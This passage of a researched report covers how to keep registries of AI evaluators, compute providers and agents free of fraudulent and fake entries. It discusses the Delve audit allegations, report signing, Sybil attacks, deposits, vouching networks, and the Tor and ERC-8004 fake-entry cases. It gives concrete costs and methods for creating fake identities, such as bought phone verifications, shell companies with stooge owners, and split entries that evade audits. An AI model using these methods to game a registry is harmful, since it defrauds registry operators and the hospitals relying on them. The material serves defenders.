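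AAL-1 matches the best current audits, and the researchers recommend it as a minimum for all developers of the most capable systems. AAL-2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. An AAL-4 audit could rule out significant deception by the company, but the researchers say neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

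Larch might do an AAL-1 audit in March and an AAL-2 audit in June, so each report should state the level of its audit. Larch's registry entry could list the highest level for which the operator has examined it. If a report were labelled with a higher level, such as AAL-3, a hospital would have good reason to be suspicious.

The researchers also want each report to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and to expire automatically when those conditions are no longer met. If the developer retrained the chatbot in July, the hospital should stop relying on Larch's June report, even if it was thorough.

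### The accusations against Delve

In March 2026 a dispute began about evaluators whose identities were apparently genuine. Delve, a San Francisco company, sells software that helps companies show they handle data securely. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) puts its valuation at $300 million. Many of its customers wanted a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls. A hospital might ask for one before it sends patient records to a supplier.

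In the post *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026), an anonymous writer whose employer was a Delve customer, accused the company of supplying ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place. According to the post, Delve also wrote the auditors' conclusions, and the accounting firms signed them without proper checks. The writer's employer could publish a page listing its security measures before it had done any of the work.

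IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes an analysis of reports from a leaked spreadsheet. The analysis found nearly identical wording, including the same grammatical errors, in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports. All 259 reports that covered controls over a period of time had the same auditor's conclusion, word for word, including a sentence with a missing word. Oliver's *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* relays a claim that 321 of 322 public security pages listed identical controls.

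Delve denied the accusations. It said it doesn't issue the reports and that the independent auditors are responsible for their own opinions. It described the allegedly fake evidence as standard templates and said customers could choose their own auditor. In a statement on 4 April, relayed by Infinity Compliance (2026), it said ongoing cybersecurity and forensic investigations had prevented it from commenting earlier.

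The Tech reports that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, then dropped the company. That doesn't prove the accusations are true. According to Lema's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms*, the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, said it would act against any members involved who turned out to have been unlicensed, skipped its inspections or done substandard work. IANS, writing on 31 March, mentioned no ruling by a court or regulator.

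### Checks that could have caught it

If the accusations are true, most of the checks in a typical registration would have missed the problem. The accounting firms had names and company records and issued the reports themselves, so nobody had to impersonate anyone. A licence check is quick and worth doing, but a licensed accountant can still sign a report without checking it. AB 1405 also relies on accountants, treating Californian accountants and firms with valid licences as meeting its independence rules if they follow their professional standards. It leaves the state's accountancy board to investigate complaints about them.

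Comparing many reports would have raised suspicion sooner. Software can find the same grammatical error in 493 documents in a few seconds, but each customer normally saw only its own report. A registry operator could make such comparisons by requiring evaluators to submit every report in confidence. Auditors legitimately use standard phrases, so similar wording alone doesn't prove that an auditor skipped the tests. The operator should compare the parts that ought to differ, such as the descriptions of what the auditor tested and found. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* suggests that "zero incidents" across dozens or hundreds of organisations should also make a reader curious.

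Questions about money and referrals would have helped too. DeepDelver estimated that more than 99% of Delve's customers had gone through two audit firms over six months, though Delve disputed that it steered them. If an audit firm gets most of its work from one software company, it risks losing that work whenever it fails one of that company's customers. DeepDelver also recalled that the price of a SOC 2 package fell from $15,000 to $6,000 during negotiations, with a second certification and a 200-hour security test included. Even if all of the money had gone to the security test, it would have come to $30 an hour, which might have led a customer to ask who would do the work.

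The most direct check is to pick finished reports at random and recheck the evidence. For a Delve customer, a reviewer could have asked who attended a board meeting and checked those people's calendars for it. According to IANS, the accusations also include conclusions written before the examination period had ended. The dates of the draft files could have shown whether this happened.

Suppose an evaluator does careless work in a fraction *p* of its many reports, and a reviewer who rechecks a careless report recognises it with probability *d*. If the operator rechecks *n* reports, the chance of catching at least one is

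1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 20%, *d* = 50% and *n* = 10, the chance of catching the evaluator is about 65%. If the evaluator never checks anything, so that *p* = 100%, four rechecks give a 94% chance. A small sample is therefore good at catching an evaluator that signs everything without checking, but much less reliable for one that only occasionally skips checks. If each recheck took 20 hours, five a year for each of the invented registry's 20 evaluators would take 2,000 hours, slightly more than one full-time employee works in a year.

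American accounting firms already inspect one another. Firms in AICPA's programme are reviewed every three years, according to its *Peer Review Summary* (2025). Lema, a vendor, points out that a new firm can sell reports before its first review, so a careless one has time to sign many of them. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes new guidance for inspecting firms that produce large numbers of SOC 2 reports. According to a summary by CertPro, the guidance encourages reviewers to examine several reports from each such firm and check how it uses templates and automated tools. An AI registry could also recheck a new evaluator's first two or three reports within weeks.

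Test cases with known answers work only if auditors don't recognise them, because any firm will do its best work when it knows it is being tested. The registry operator could ask a cooperative company to plant a few faults in its system and order an ordinary audit. An evaluator that signs without inspecting the system will miss the faults.

A complaints channel might have helped less than hoped, because the customers, who were best placed to notice problems, also wanted clean reports. DeepDelver admits that colleagues adopted policies they knew to be inaccurate because they lacked the time to rewrite them. The group began to investigate only after hundreds of customers were told by email that Delve had leaked their reports.

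### A signature on every report

Forgery is easier to prevent. Suppose a developer with a leaky chatbot writes its own favourable report under Larch's name. AB 1405 requires a signed and dated statement in each report but doesn't require a cryptographic key. The developer could copy Larch's registration number from an advertisement and paste in a scanned signature. A hospital would have to call Larch to discover the forgery.

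An AI registry can include a public key in Larch's entry and require Larch to sign every report with the matching private key.

1. Larch states in the report which version of the chatbot it tested, identified by the fingerprint of its files, as well as the scope, the assurance level, the test dates and an expiry date.
2. One of Larch's authorised employees signs the report with a personal key. Larch has used its registered key to certify this employee's key for audits of medical chatbots until the end of the year.
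3. Larch sends the fingerprint of the signed report to a transparency log, which records the time.
4. The hospital's software looks up Larch in the registry's signed list. It checks Larch's signature on the employee's certificate and the employee's signature on the report, and makes sure that nobody has withdrawn either key.
5. It checks that the report is in the log, hasn't expired and covers the version of the chatbot that the hospital wants to use.

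The developer's forgery fails at step 4 because the developer doesn't have the employee's key. A report also fails the check if the developer deletes an embarrassing finding from it, or if a trainee without a certificate signs it. Step 5 detects when a genuine report is about an older version of the chatbot. If the chatbot runs on the developer's own servers, the hospital can't compute its fingerprint and needs an attestation from those servers instead.

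If someone stole the employee's key, they could backdate a false report, but the log would show that the report arrived after Larch withdrew the key. Larch could also log the start of each audit. If the developer hired three evaluators and published only the most favorable report, the hospital would see two audits without a result and could ask about them.

Developers often have good reasons to keep parts of a report secret. Larch can fingerprint each section separately and sign the list of fingerprints. The developer can then remove a section that contains trade secrets, and the hospital can still verify the rest and see that a section is missing.

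None of this detects a careless report. Larch's signature would be equally valid whether Larch spent three weeks on the chatbot or never opened it. If the accounting firms in the Delve case had signed all 494 reports with registered keys, every signature would have been valid.

Signatures do make a careless evaluator easier to investigate. Larch can't plausibly deny issuing a report unless it claims that someone stole its key, and the operator can use the log to find and count every other report that Larch signed. Suppose Larch has three auditors who each work 1,760 hours a year, and a proper audit takes 80 hours. They can complete at most 66 audits a year, so 250 signed reports in one year would need an explanation. Larch may have hired subcontractors, but the operator should recheck its reports first.

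## Limiting how many entries one party can hold

Suppose Larch Assurance passes every check. Its owner then forms 19 more companies, lends them the same auditors and registers them as evaluators. Every entry is true, because the companies exist, their staff can find leaks and the right people sign the reports. But if the registry also lists 20 independent evaluators and draws panels of three by lot, Larch's owner has an even chance of controlling a majority of any given panel. The operator therefore has to check how many separate parties are behind its entries, as well as whether each entry is true.

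### Douceur's result

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur concluded that when computers know each other only through messages, one party can always pose as several unless a central authority vouches that each identity belongs to a different party. The only exceptions were under conditions he considered unrealistic in a large system.

His model favors the defenders by assuming that every message arrives, nobody can block anyone else, and nobody can break the encryption. Without an authority to consult, a computer in this model can either test newcomers itself or accept those that existing members vouch for.

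Two newcomers can prove to a stranger that they are separate only by doing something together that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time one machine needs to solve one. An attacker whose machine is 50 times as powerful as the weakest machine the test has to admit can pass as 50 newcomers. If the tests take place one after another, the attacker can use the same machine for each and pass as any number of newcomers.

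Vouching has similar problems. If a newcomer needs three members to vouch for it, an attacker who obtains three entries can use them to admit any number of others. An attacker can also take advantage of members testing newcomers at different times. Suppose there are 200 honest members, and a newcomer needs ten of them to vouch for it. An attacker with one weak machine can split the members into 20 groups of ten and pass each group's test under a different name, gaining 20 entries.

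Douceur listed three conditions for a system without an authority. All parties must have nearly equal resources, everyone must test all newcomers at the same time, and the number of parties required to vouch for a newcomer must exceed the number of dishonest parties in the system.

A signed registry has a central authority, its operator, so Douceur's result doesn't mean it must fail. But the operator solves the problem only if it certifies that different entries belong to different parties. Checking only that each company exists doesn't establish this. Douceur also warned that some systems implicitly depend on an authority. For example, a registry that allows one entry per phone number relies on phone companies to limit how many numbers a person can get.

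An operator that can't be sure who is behind each entry can either make extra entries expensive or ensure that they give their owner no extra influence.

### What a fake entry costs

An operator can charge a fee and demand a deposit, which is money that the applicant locks up and forfeits if the entry turns out to be false. The average cost of a fake entry to an attacker is then

fee + (cost of capital × deposit × time) + (chance of forfeiture × deposit) + cost of passing the identity check.

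Take a fee of $100, a deposit of $5,000, a capital cost of 5% a year, an attack that lasts half a year, a 30% chance of forfeiture and a $200 identity check. The cost is

100 + (0.05 × 5,000 × 0.5) + (0.3 × 5,000) + 200 = 100 + 125 + 1,500 + 200 = $1,925.

The attacker who added 1,800 fakes to the invented registry of 200 compute providers would pay about $3.5 million. The attacker would also need $9 million in cash for the deposits, and could lose all of it at once if the operator discovered that the entries had one owner.

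Most of the $1,925 comes from the chance of forfeiture, so the deposit is worth little if the operator rarely finds fakes.

| Chance of forfeiture | Cost of one fake | Cost of 20 fake evaluators | Cost of 1,800 fake providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $425 | $8,500 | $765,000 |
| 5% | $675 | $13,500 | $1.2 million |
| 30% | $1,925 | $38,500 | $3.5 million |
| 60% | $3,425 | $68,500 | $6.2 million |
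| 90% | $4,925 | $98,500 | $8.9 million |

The same deposit protects the list of providers much better than the list of evaluators. If a developer would pay $100,000 for a favourable verdict, an attacker with 20 fake evaluators has a 50% chance of being able to sell one, which is worth $50,000 on average. If the chance of forfeiting the deposits is 30%, the average income from the first panel covers the expected cost of the attack.

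The operator could raise the deposit for evaluators to $50,000, which would bring the cost of 20 fakes to $331,000. But this would hit small honest evaluators hardest. A large company that can borrow at 5% would pay $2,500 a year to finance the deposit. A two-person firm that pays 20% on its overdraft would pay $10,000 a year, and its bank might refuse the loan. If the firm saw a 2% chance each year that the operator would wrongly take the deposit, that would add an expected loss of $1,000 a year. With a $5,000 deposit, these two costs would total $1,100 a year instead of $11,000.

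The operator should keep the deposit for some months after an entry leaves the list. Otherwise, an attacker could cause harm, withdraw the entry and collect the money before anyone complained. Forfeited deposits should go to the victims or to a charity, because an operator that kept them would profit from accusing honest applicants.

### Prices of fake accounts

The last term in the formula is what an attacker pays to pass the identity check, which can be far less than the check costs the operator. One common check is a code sent by text message to a phone. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, introduced an index that records daily what sellers charge to receive these codes for customers who want fake accounts. The index covers 197 countries and more than 500 online platforms.

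The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025.

| Country of the phone number | Average price of one verification | Price of 1,800 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $8,874 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $5,832 |
| United States | $0.26 | $468 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $180 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $144 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. In the other three countries, a phone check adds almost nothing to the cost of an attack.

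When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with numbers from one large seller and more than 90% of the time with numbers from another. Much of the difference came from the type of number. Cheap virtual numbers can often be identified as belonging to a business service, and many platforms block them, but a number from a physical SIM card looks like an ordinary customer's. If both sellers charged the American average, a working account would cost about $1.24 from the first and less than $0.29 from the second. An operator that blocks virtual numbers might therefore raise the price several times over without deterring anyone.

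Accounts that have passed stricter checks are also for sale. *SecuritySnack*, from the security company DomainTools, describes a Chinese-language shop that sells TikTok accounts labelled as having passed real-name verification. It also describes Google advertising accounts with elevated trust, priced from £5 to €300. An operator should look for such offers before assuming that its own check costs an attacker $200. If someone sells a pass for $20, each fake entry in the example costs $180 less.

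### Providers that split themselves up

A dishonest compute provider can sometimes protect its deposits by splitting its claim into many small ones. *Capacity oracles*, by the blockchain researchers maryam and mike (2026), analyses this for networks that pay suppliers to keep processors available.

Suppose Tern Compute has 100 processors, and a registry pays providers in proportion to the capacity they prove. Each month, the registry audits each entry with 10% probability. An audited provider must deliver everything it claimed or lose its deposit. If Tern registers honestly with one entry, it earns on average a tenth of the full reward for 100 processors.

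Tern could instead register 500 entries of one processor each. The registry would audit about 50 of them in any month, and Tern could assign its real processors to those. It would be caught only if the registry picked more than 100 entries at once, which would happen less than once in a billion months. Tern would earn five times the honest reward. A larger deposit would not deter it, because it would almost never forfeit the deposit and the forfeiture term in the formula would be close to zero. This assumes that Tern can afford 500 deposits, and it would still have to pay the fees and the cost of capital.

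The operator can prevent this by testing all entries at the same moment, as Douceur's second condition requires. It can also set a minimum size for each entry. If the minimum were 50 processors, three audits at once would expose Tern. With only ten entries, three audits would coincide in about 7% of months.

maryam and mike also studied rewards that grow faster than capacity, so that one entry with 100 processors earns more than two with 50. In one of their calculations, with a 1.7% chance of an audit, a supplier that registered 44 entries, each claiming a fifth of its capacity, earned 44% more than an honest one. When they doubled the chance to 3.4%, honesty paid best. They estimate that a deposit of about ten times the cost of running a supplier's full capacity is enough in most cases. But they acknowledge that large deposits disadvantage suppliers with little capital, and that such rewards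 favour large suppliers.

### Proof of work

A registry can demand computation instead of money. In a proof of work, the applicant's computer has to solve a puzzle that takes many attempts to solve but only one calculation to check. *Utilizing Public Blockchains for the Sybil-Resistant Bootstrapping of Distributed Anonymity Services* (Matzutt, Pennekamp and colleagues, 2020) uses proof of work to maintain a list without an operator. Its system, AnonBoot, lists computers that offer to hide other people's internet traffic or payments, and keeps the list on the Bitcoin blockchain. With the settings in one of the paper's examples, AnonBoot works as follows.

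1. A new round begins every 12 Bitcoin blocks, or about every two hours.
2. Each computer that wants to be on the list searches for a number that solves a puzzle made from its own public key and the newest block.
3. It publishes the solution within three blocks, or about half an hour.
4. Users' software accepts only computers with a valid solution from the current round.

Nobody can start early, because the puzzle depends on the newest block, which doesn't exist until the round begins. The puzzle also contains the public key, so nobody can reuse a solution under another name. The deadline makes everyone work at roughly the same time, so AnonBoot nearly meets Douceur's condition on timing.

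Computational puzzles can't meet the condition on equal resources, because some computers solve them much faster than others. With Bitcoin's puzzle, a server in one test was about 100 times as fast as an old desktop computer, and specialised Bitcoin hardware is reportedly 100 million times as fast. Puzzles that need a lot of memory narrow the gap. With two of these, the server was only 7.5 and 12.7 times as fast as the desktop. But if the puzzle is just easy enough for the desktop to finish in time, an attacker would still need only about 140 to 240 such servers to obtain 1,800 entries, and could rent them for half an hour per round.

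Proof of work is a poor fit for an AI registry. A compute provider owns thousands of processors and can use idle ones to solve the puzzles, whereas a small evaluator may own only a few laptops. The parties with the most hardware would get the most entries, though there is no reason to think they are more honest.

Ordinary proof of work also makes honest members compute continually, even when nobody is attacking (Gupta, Saia and Young, 2019, *Resource-Competitive Sybil Defenses*). *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) sets out a common argument that this makes the method futile. The argument is that honest members have to repeatedly spend a fixed fraction of what the attacker spends, which has to exceed the value of what they are protecting, so they soon spend more than it is worth. The *Notes* add that there are reasons to be less pessimistic.

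One reason is that the fraction need not be fixed. *Bankrupting Sybil Despite Churn* (Gupta, Saia and Young, 2020) presents Ergo, a system that makes the puzzle harder when many newcomers arrive. Ergo estimates how often honest newcomers join. If it estimates one a day, each newcomer's puzzle has a difficulty of 1 plus the number of others who joined in the past day.

Suppose an attacker adds 100 fakes a day. Every newcomer then faces a difficulty of about 100, so the attacker does about 100 × 100 = 10,000 units of work a day, while the one honest newcomer does about 100, the square root of the attacker's total. Ergo also gives all members an easy puzzle whenever the number of arrivals and departures exceeds an eleventh of the membership, and removes those who don't solve it in time. If there were 220 honest members, together they would do at most about another 1,100 units of work a day,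 far less than the attacker's 10,000.

Ergo keeps fakes below a sixth of the list if the attacker can solve no more than an eighteenth of the puzzles when everyone is solving them at once. A large compute provider might well exceed that share. A registry could instead apply the same rule to its application fee, raising it during a rush. This would make a sudden flood expensive, but an attacker who spread 20 fake evaluators over a year would pay hardly more per entry than an honest applicant. A rival could also flood the registry to raise the fee beyond what newcomers can afford.

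### Counting owners instead of entries

Raising the price of entries always burdens honest applicants to some extent. The operator can avoid much of this burden by letting people register as many entries as they like and counting owners instead of entries wherever the number matters.

To choose a panel, the registry's software would first draw three owners at random and then one evaluator belonging to each. Larch's owner, with 20 companies, would count as one of 21 owners and could get at most one seat, with a chance of 3 in 21, or 14%. If the software drew entries instead, the owner's chance of getting at least one seat would be 88%. In the registry of compute providers, an attacker with 1,800 fakes under one known owner would receive 1 in 201 randomly assigned jobs instead of nine out of ten.

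A cap on entries per owner is simpler, because relying parties' software doesn't need ownership data. But a cap of three would stop an honest provider with five data centres from listing each one separately. A cap is therefore more useful against flooding, where the operator wants to limit how many applications its reviewers have to read.

Counting owners can also distribute work badly. If every owner received the same number of jobs, a provider with 4 processors would get as many as one with 4,000. For compute providers, the software can instead share out jobs according to how many of their processors have passed a simultaneous test. An owner who splits 100 processors among 50 companies then gets no more jobs, because the total is still 100 processors. No similar quantity exists for evaluators, because an owner can send the same two skilled auditors to take the competence test for 20 companies.

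### Subsidiaries and shell companies

The operator can count owners only if it knows who they are, and companies are easy to create. Ian Carroll spent about $177 to set up a Kentucky company called Stripe, Inc and get a website certificate for it. Twenty such companies would cost about $3,540, less than one $5,000 deposit.

The registry should count companies controlled by the same person or parent company as one owner. A rule based only on shareholdings is easy to evade. The British register, for example, generally lists people who hold more than 25% of a company's shares or votes, so four friends with exactly a quarter each might not appear. The operator should also ask who can appoint the directors, who lends the company money and who gets the profits. Official ownership records can confirm some of the answers, and the rules can let the operator take the deposits on every company in the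 group if an answer is false.

Many subsidiaries have honest purposes. A provider may need a separate company in each country to employ staff or to keep customers' data under local law. Two rival evaluators may also share an investor who owns 30% of each and has no say in their audits. The operator can list every company separately but never put two with a common investor on the same panel. Two independent evaluators lose little if the operator groups them by mistake, but failing to group companies that an attacker controls could give the attacker a majority on the panel.

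A shell company with a stooge as its owner is harder to detect. The stooge has a real passport, has passed the identity check and appears in the official records as the only shareholder. If each stooge charges $1,000, the cost of 20 fake evaluators rises from $38,500 to $58,500. The registry operator can make this riskier for the attacker by returning deposits only to a bank account in the registered owner's name, because the attacker would then have to trust each stooge not to keep the $5,000 deposit.

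### Vouching networks

Members who know an applicant may be able to tell whether it is independent. A rule that only counts how many members vouch for an applicant fails, by Douceur's argument, because an attacker who gets enough fakes admitted can use them to approve more. A vouching network can avoid this by limiting how much trust passes from one member to the next, so that fakes can't create more trust by vouching for each other.

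*AgentValve* (October 2026) applies this idea to payments between AI agents. It is meant to replace public ratings, which an attacker can push past a typical trust threshold on the ERC-8004 registries for a few cents or less. Each agent can extend limited amounts of trust to others. If agent A gives agent C a link of 10 units, payments totaling up to 10 units can depend on that link at any one time. An agent may pay a stranger only if links with enough unused capacity lead from the payer to the stranger. The payment can be split among several routes, and it reserves capacity on every link it uses.

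Suppose two honest agents each have a link of 10 units to an agent that an attacker controls, and no other links lead from honest agents to the attacker's agents. The attacker creates any number of fake agents and connects them to each other with links of 1,000 units. The honest agents still can't have more than 20 units of payments at risk at any one time.

1. Divide all agents into an honest group and the attacker's group. Only the two links of 10 units lead from the first group to the second.
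2. Consider a payment of *W* units from an honest agent to one of the fakes. It travels along one or more routes, which carry amounts *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on that add up to *W*.
3. Every route starts in the honest group and ends in the attacker's, so it has to cross at least one of the two links. The route that carries *w*₁ reserves at least *w*₁ units there, and likewise for the others. Altogether, the payment reserves at least *W* units on the two links.
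4. No two payments can reserve the same unit of capacity at the same time. The unsettled payments to all the fakes together therefore can't exceed 10 + 10 = 20 units.

The argument doesn't depend on how many fakes there are or how they are linked. If one fake has received 12 units and another 8, the system blocks even a 1-unit payment to a third.

When a buyer reports bad service, the capacity the payment reserved disappears permanently. When the buyer is satisfied, the capacity becomes available again, and the buyer's direct link to the seller grows by the amount of the payment.

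The designers tested the limit on a network of 1,055 accounts and 1,628 links derived from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. They marked five parts of the network as the attacker's and attached up to 10,000 fakes to each. For each part, the amount at risk stayed at the capacity of the links leading into it, however many fakes there were. Under two policies based on public ratings, the amount grew in proportion to the number of fakes, so 10,000 fakes put 10,000 times as much at risk as one. The test gives some assurance that the software follows the proof. It is weaker evidence of how much AgentValve would outperform a real rating system, because the designers set up the two policies so that the amount at risk would grow this way.

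The limit depends on a set of starting agents, called TrustRoots, that supply the network's first links and that everyone must assume to be honest. A new seller can get a link from a TrustRoot by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the link's capacity, so an attacker pays one unit for each extra unit of exposure. A new buyer can make a first payment through a TrustRoot without having a link to it. If an attacker controlled that TrustRoot, such payments would not have to cross a link from an honest agent, and step 3 of the proof would fail. AgentValve therefore still needs someone to choose trustworthy starting agents, as we would expect from Douceur's result.

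The 20-unit limit also applies to the amount at risk at one time, not to total losses. If buyers don't notice the fraud before a deadline, the attacker can use the same capacity again. An attacker who took 20 units a week unnoticed would have 1,040 after a year. An attacker can also provide good service for a while, collect larger links from satisfied buyers and then cheat them. When buyers report a bad agent, the links that their payments crossed lose capacity, which also limits any of the owner's other agents behind those links. But any of the owner's agents that honest buyers reach through separate links keep their trust.

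The protection also causes some honest users' payments to be refused. On the network derived from Ethereum, AgentValve accepted only half of the test payments between randomly chosen agents, even with its most generous settings. In 44% of cases, the links could not have carried the payment by any route. With the same settings, AgentValve accepted every payment on an artificial network with 8,192 agents and many more links. A young registry, in which few members know each other, would probably have the same difficulty as the Ethereum network.

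An AI registry could use the same principle to admit evaluators. Each new evaluator would need one unit of trust, which must reach it through links from the founding members and stays reserved for as long as the evaluator is listed. If an attacker persuaded three honest evaluators to vouch for fakes with one unit each, at most three fakes could get in. If the registry instead required only that three members vouch for each newcomer, those three fakes could then admit any number of others. The trust requirement would also exclude competent evaluators with no connections to members, so the operator would need another way to admit them.

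### Why proof of personhood doesn't carry over

Some online services limit each human being to one account. They issue a credential after, for instance, scanning the person's iris and checking that nobody with the same iris has registered before. This is called proof of personhood, and it works because each person has only one body.

A company can do so in an afternoon. One person can legally own ten companies, and thousands of people can jointly own one, so the number of people doesn't determine the number of independent organisations. If a registry required one personal credential per entry, Larch's owner could ask 20 employees to lend theirs. This would be easier for a large company than a small one, and a sole trader with one honest business would gain nothing.

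The number of AI agents is tied even less closely to the number of people. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) formally describes an agent by its identifier, keys, declared abilities, underlying AI model and how independently it acts. An owner can copy an agent and give the copy a new identifier and keys at almost no cost. Agents with different owners may also run on the same model and make the same mistakes, so a customer who consults two of them may not get an independent second opinion.

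A personal credential can still help if the registry attaches it to the person responsible for an agent or company rather than treating each entry as a person. The registry can then count responsible people the same way it counts owners. An attacker seeking 20 seats in a lottery would have to recruit 20 people, while a company running 1,000 agents for honest reasons could list them all under one name.

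## Finding and removing fake entries

Some fakes, such as companies owned on paper by stooges, will probably get through the admission checks. The operator therefore has to keep checking listed entries for fakes and remove them without also removing honest providers and evaluators.

### Watching how fast newcomers arrive

A sudden rush of new entries is the easiest sign to notice. The Tor Project has a program that compares each hourly list of relays with earlier ones and emails staff if 50 or more relays are new. *Identifying and characterizing Sybils in the Tor network* (2016) applied the same rule to nine years of archived lists. The rule raised 47 alarms, all of which seemed worth investigating. The median list had six new relays, so normal variation rarely came near the threshold. The number of attacks the rule missed is unknown because there is no complete record of which relays were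 fake.

Honest operators can also cause a rush of apparently new entries. After the discovery of Heartbleed, a serious flaw in a widely used encryption library, the Tor Project asked relay operators to generate new keys, which make existing relays look new. Most of the operators who replaced their keys did so within two days.

Suppose the AI registry receives an average of two applications a week, arriving independently. An alarm triggered by seven or more applications in a week would go off by chance about once every four years. An attacker who submitted 1,800 fake providers in a month would trigger it immediately. But 20 fake evaluators spread over a year would add fewer than one application every two weeks, and the alarm would more likely than not stay silent all year.

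### When the flood hits the reviewers

Reviewers still have to check the applications after an alarm goes off. At two hours each, 10,000 applications would take 20,000 hours, or more than 11 years for one reviewer working 1,760 hours a year. If the operator told its reviewers to hurry and they approved 1% of 10,000 fakes, the attacker would get 100 entries.

The operator can have software do the quick checks of domains and company records first. If those checks rejected 95% of a flood of 10,000 applications, one reviewer would need about seven months to review the remaining 500. Renewals should have their own queue, so that a flood can't delay honest entries past their expiry dates. Applicants who have paid a deposit could have another. The operator should never automatically approve applications that have waited too long, since an attacker could then obtain entries by making the queue longer.

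A network without reviewers can also be overwhelmed, as I2P was in February 2026. I2P hides its users' activity by passing their traffic through one another's computers, which it calls routers. Chef K's *Users Reporting Network Under Attack* reproduces messages from I2P's developers on 3 February. One developer reported 15,000 new routers. The success rate for building connections had fallen from 50% to 13% across the network, and from 95% to 2% for that developer's own traffic.

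On the same day, the people who control Kimwolf, a network of hijacked TV boxes and other devices, said they had accidentally disrupted I2P while trying to connect 700,000 of them to it. Krebs on Security (2026) reports this claim and an estimate from I2P's founder that the network normally has 15,000 to 20,000 devices on any given day. The claimed figure far exceeds what the developers saw, but even 15,000 new devices would have nearly doubled the network. About a week later, I2P was still running at half its normal capacity.

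b10c (2026) reported in *Attack on I2P* that some Bitcoin nodes' lists of working I2P addresses had been shrinking slowly since the attack began, presumably because genuine computers behind those addresses had stopped answering. An AI registry that automatically deletes entries that don't answer could lose genuine providers in the same way, so it should pause these deletions during a flood.

### Holding new entries on probation

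An operator can list newcomers but limit what they may do at first. A provider on probation might accept jobs with public data but not patient records, and an evaluator might publish reports but not sit on panels or vouch for others.

Similarly, a Tor relay in 2016 had to wait at least 96 hours before it could help run the directory of onion services, which are websites hidden inside Tor. In February 2017, a delay of this kind meant that the Tor Project began removing a group of 57 relays before they could serve in the directory (Goulet, 2017, *The 9001-9051-v0.2.8.9 Gang*). The relays shared port numbers and a software version. nusenu (2017), a pseudonymous researcher who tracks suspicious relays, had noticed that their key fingerprints also followed a pattern, which linked relays at different hosting companies.

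Probation should last longer than the operator usually takes to find a fake. If an attacker adds 20 fakes a week and the operator finds each one after six weeks, about 120 fakes are on the list at any time, but an eight-week probation would keep all of them off panels. Honest newcomers would lose eight weeks of panel fees, and an attacker whose fakes stay hidden for longer than that could still get them onto panels.

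### Grouping entries that resemble each other

Someone who runs 50 relays will often update and restart them together. Sybilhunter, the program used in the 2016 study, charts uptime with a column for each relay and a row for each hour, and places relays with similar patterns next to each other. Relays that went offline together then appear as a block. An AI registry could also look for simultaneous outages, as well as web domains bought on the same day, deposits from the same bank account and descriptions with the same typing errors.

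Entries that resemble each other may still belong to an honest operator. Tor asks anyone with several relays to declare them as a family, so that users' software never sends one connection through two of them. Some honest operators forget to do this, and the 2016 study calls their relays "benign Sybils".

Investigators can also notice a pattern and explain it wrongly. *Malicious relays and the health of the Tor network* (gk, 2022) gives the Tor Project's own account of one such case. In December 2020, staff noticed that dozens of relays had been joining at exactly midnight on the first of each month and then slowly disappearing. They suspected a bug in Tor's software. In September 2021, they found relays that seemed to have one operator but declared no family and gave no contact address. The directory authorities rejected these relays, but similar ones kept replacing them. At the end of October,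 an anonymous user's tip led staff to a large group of relays, later named KAX17. After staff began watching this group closely, both the monthly arrivals and the replacements stopped, so gk thinks it fair to assume that the same operator was behind them all.

At KAX17's peak, a Tor user had a 16% chance of connecting through one of its relays first and a 35% chance of having one as the middle relay, according to Security Affairs' *KAX17 threat actor is attempting to deanonymize Tor users*. The group's purpose is unknown. In The Record's *A mysterious threat actor is running hundreds of malicious Tor relays*, nusenu doubts that it was academic research, because the group had been active since 2017, and researchers would not replace relays that Tor had removed or use its mailing list to try to weaken its policies. An AI registry that consults its members about removals should expect some of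 the advice to come from owners of fake entries.

gk blames too little investment in detection tools, a lack of trust between volunteers, staff and directory authorities, and above all an organisation that was not set up for the work. A small registry could easily have the same problems.

### What the ERC-8004 entries contain

The study of ERC-8004 by Xiong and colleagues is the largest published search for fakes in an AI registry. They collected every registration and rating on three blockchains, from the registries' launch in late January and early February 2026 to 13 May. They also downloaded the files the entries link to and recorded transaction fees and payments.

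| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Entries with no link to a file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Entries with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Entries registered in batches | 48% | under 0.1% | 8% |
| Reviewers who wrote ratings | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings by flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
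| Median cost of writing a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The paper's abstract describes the services in the third row as live, but the researchers checked only that a file declared one.

On Ethereum, 446 batch transactions created nearly half of all entries, and the largest created 182. On BNB Smart Chain, only 22 entries came from batches, and ownership is spread over many wallets. But 49,187 entries share a single description of a trading agent, and almost all of them are on that chain. Checking for reused text can therefore catch somebody who avoids the batch and ownership checks by registering agents one at a time from different wallets. A popular tool could also fill in the same text for thousands of separate customers, so the registry operator would still have to find out who owns the entries.

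Many empty entries are also innocent. Xiong and colleagues consider it legitimate to reserve an identity before the agent is ready, as people do with web domains. Someone who owns many entries may be distributing them to others. For example, an account linked to the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses. The researchers recommend hiding inactive entries from searches, which protects users without accusing anyone. This would harm few owners, because most who later filled in an empty entry did so within a day.

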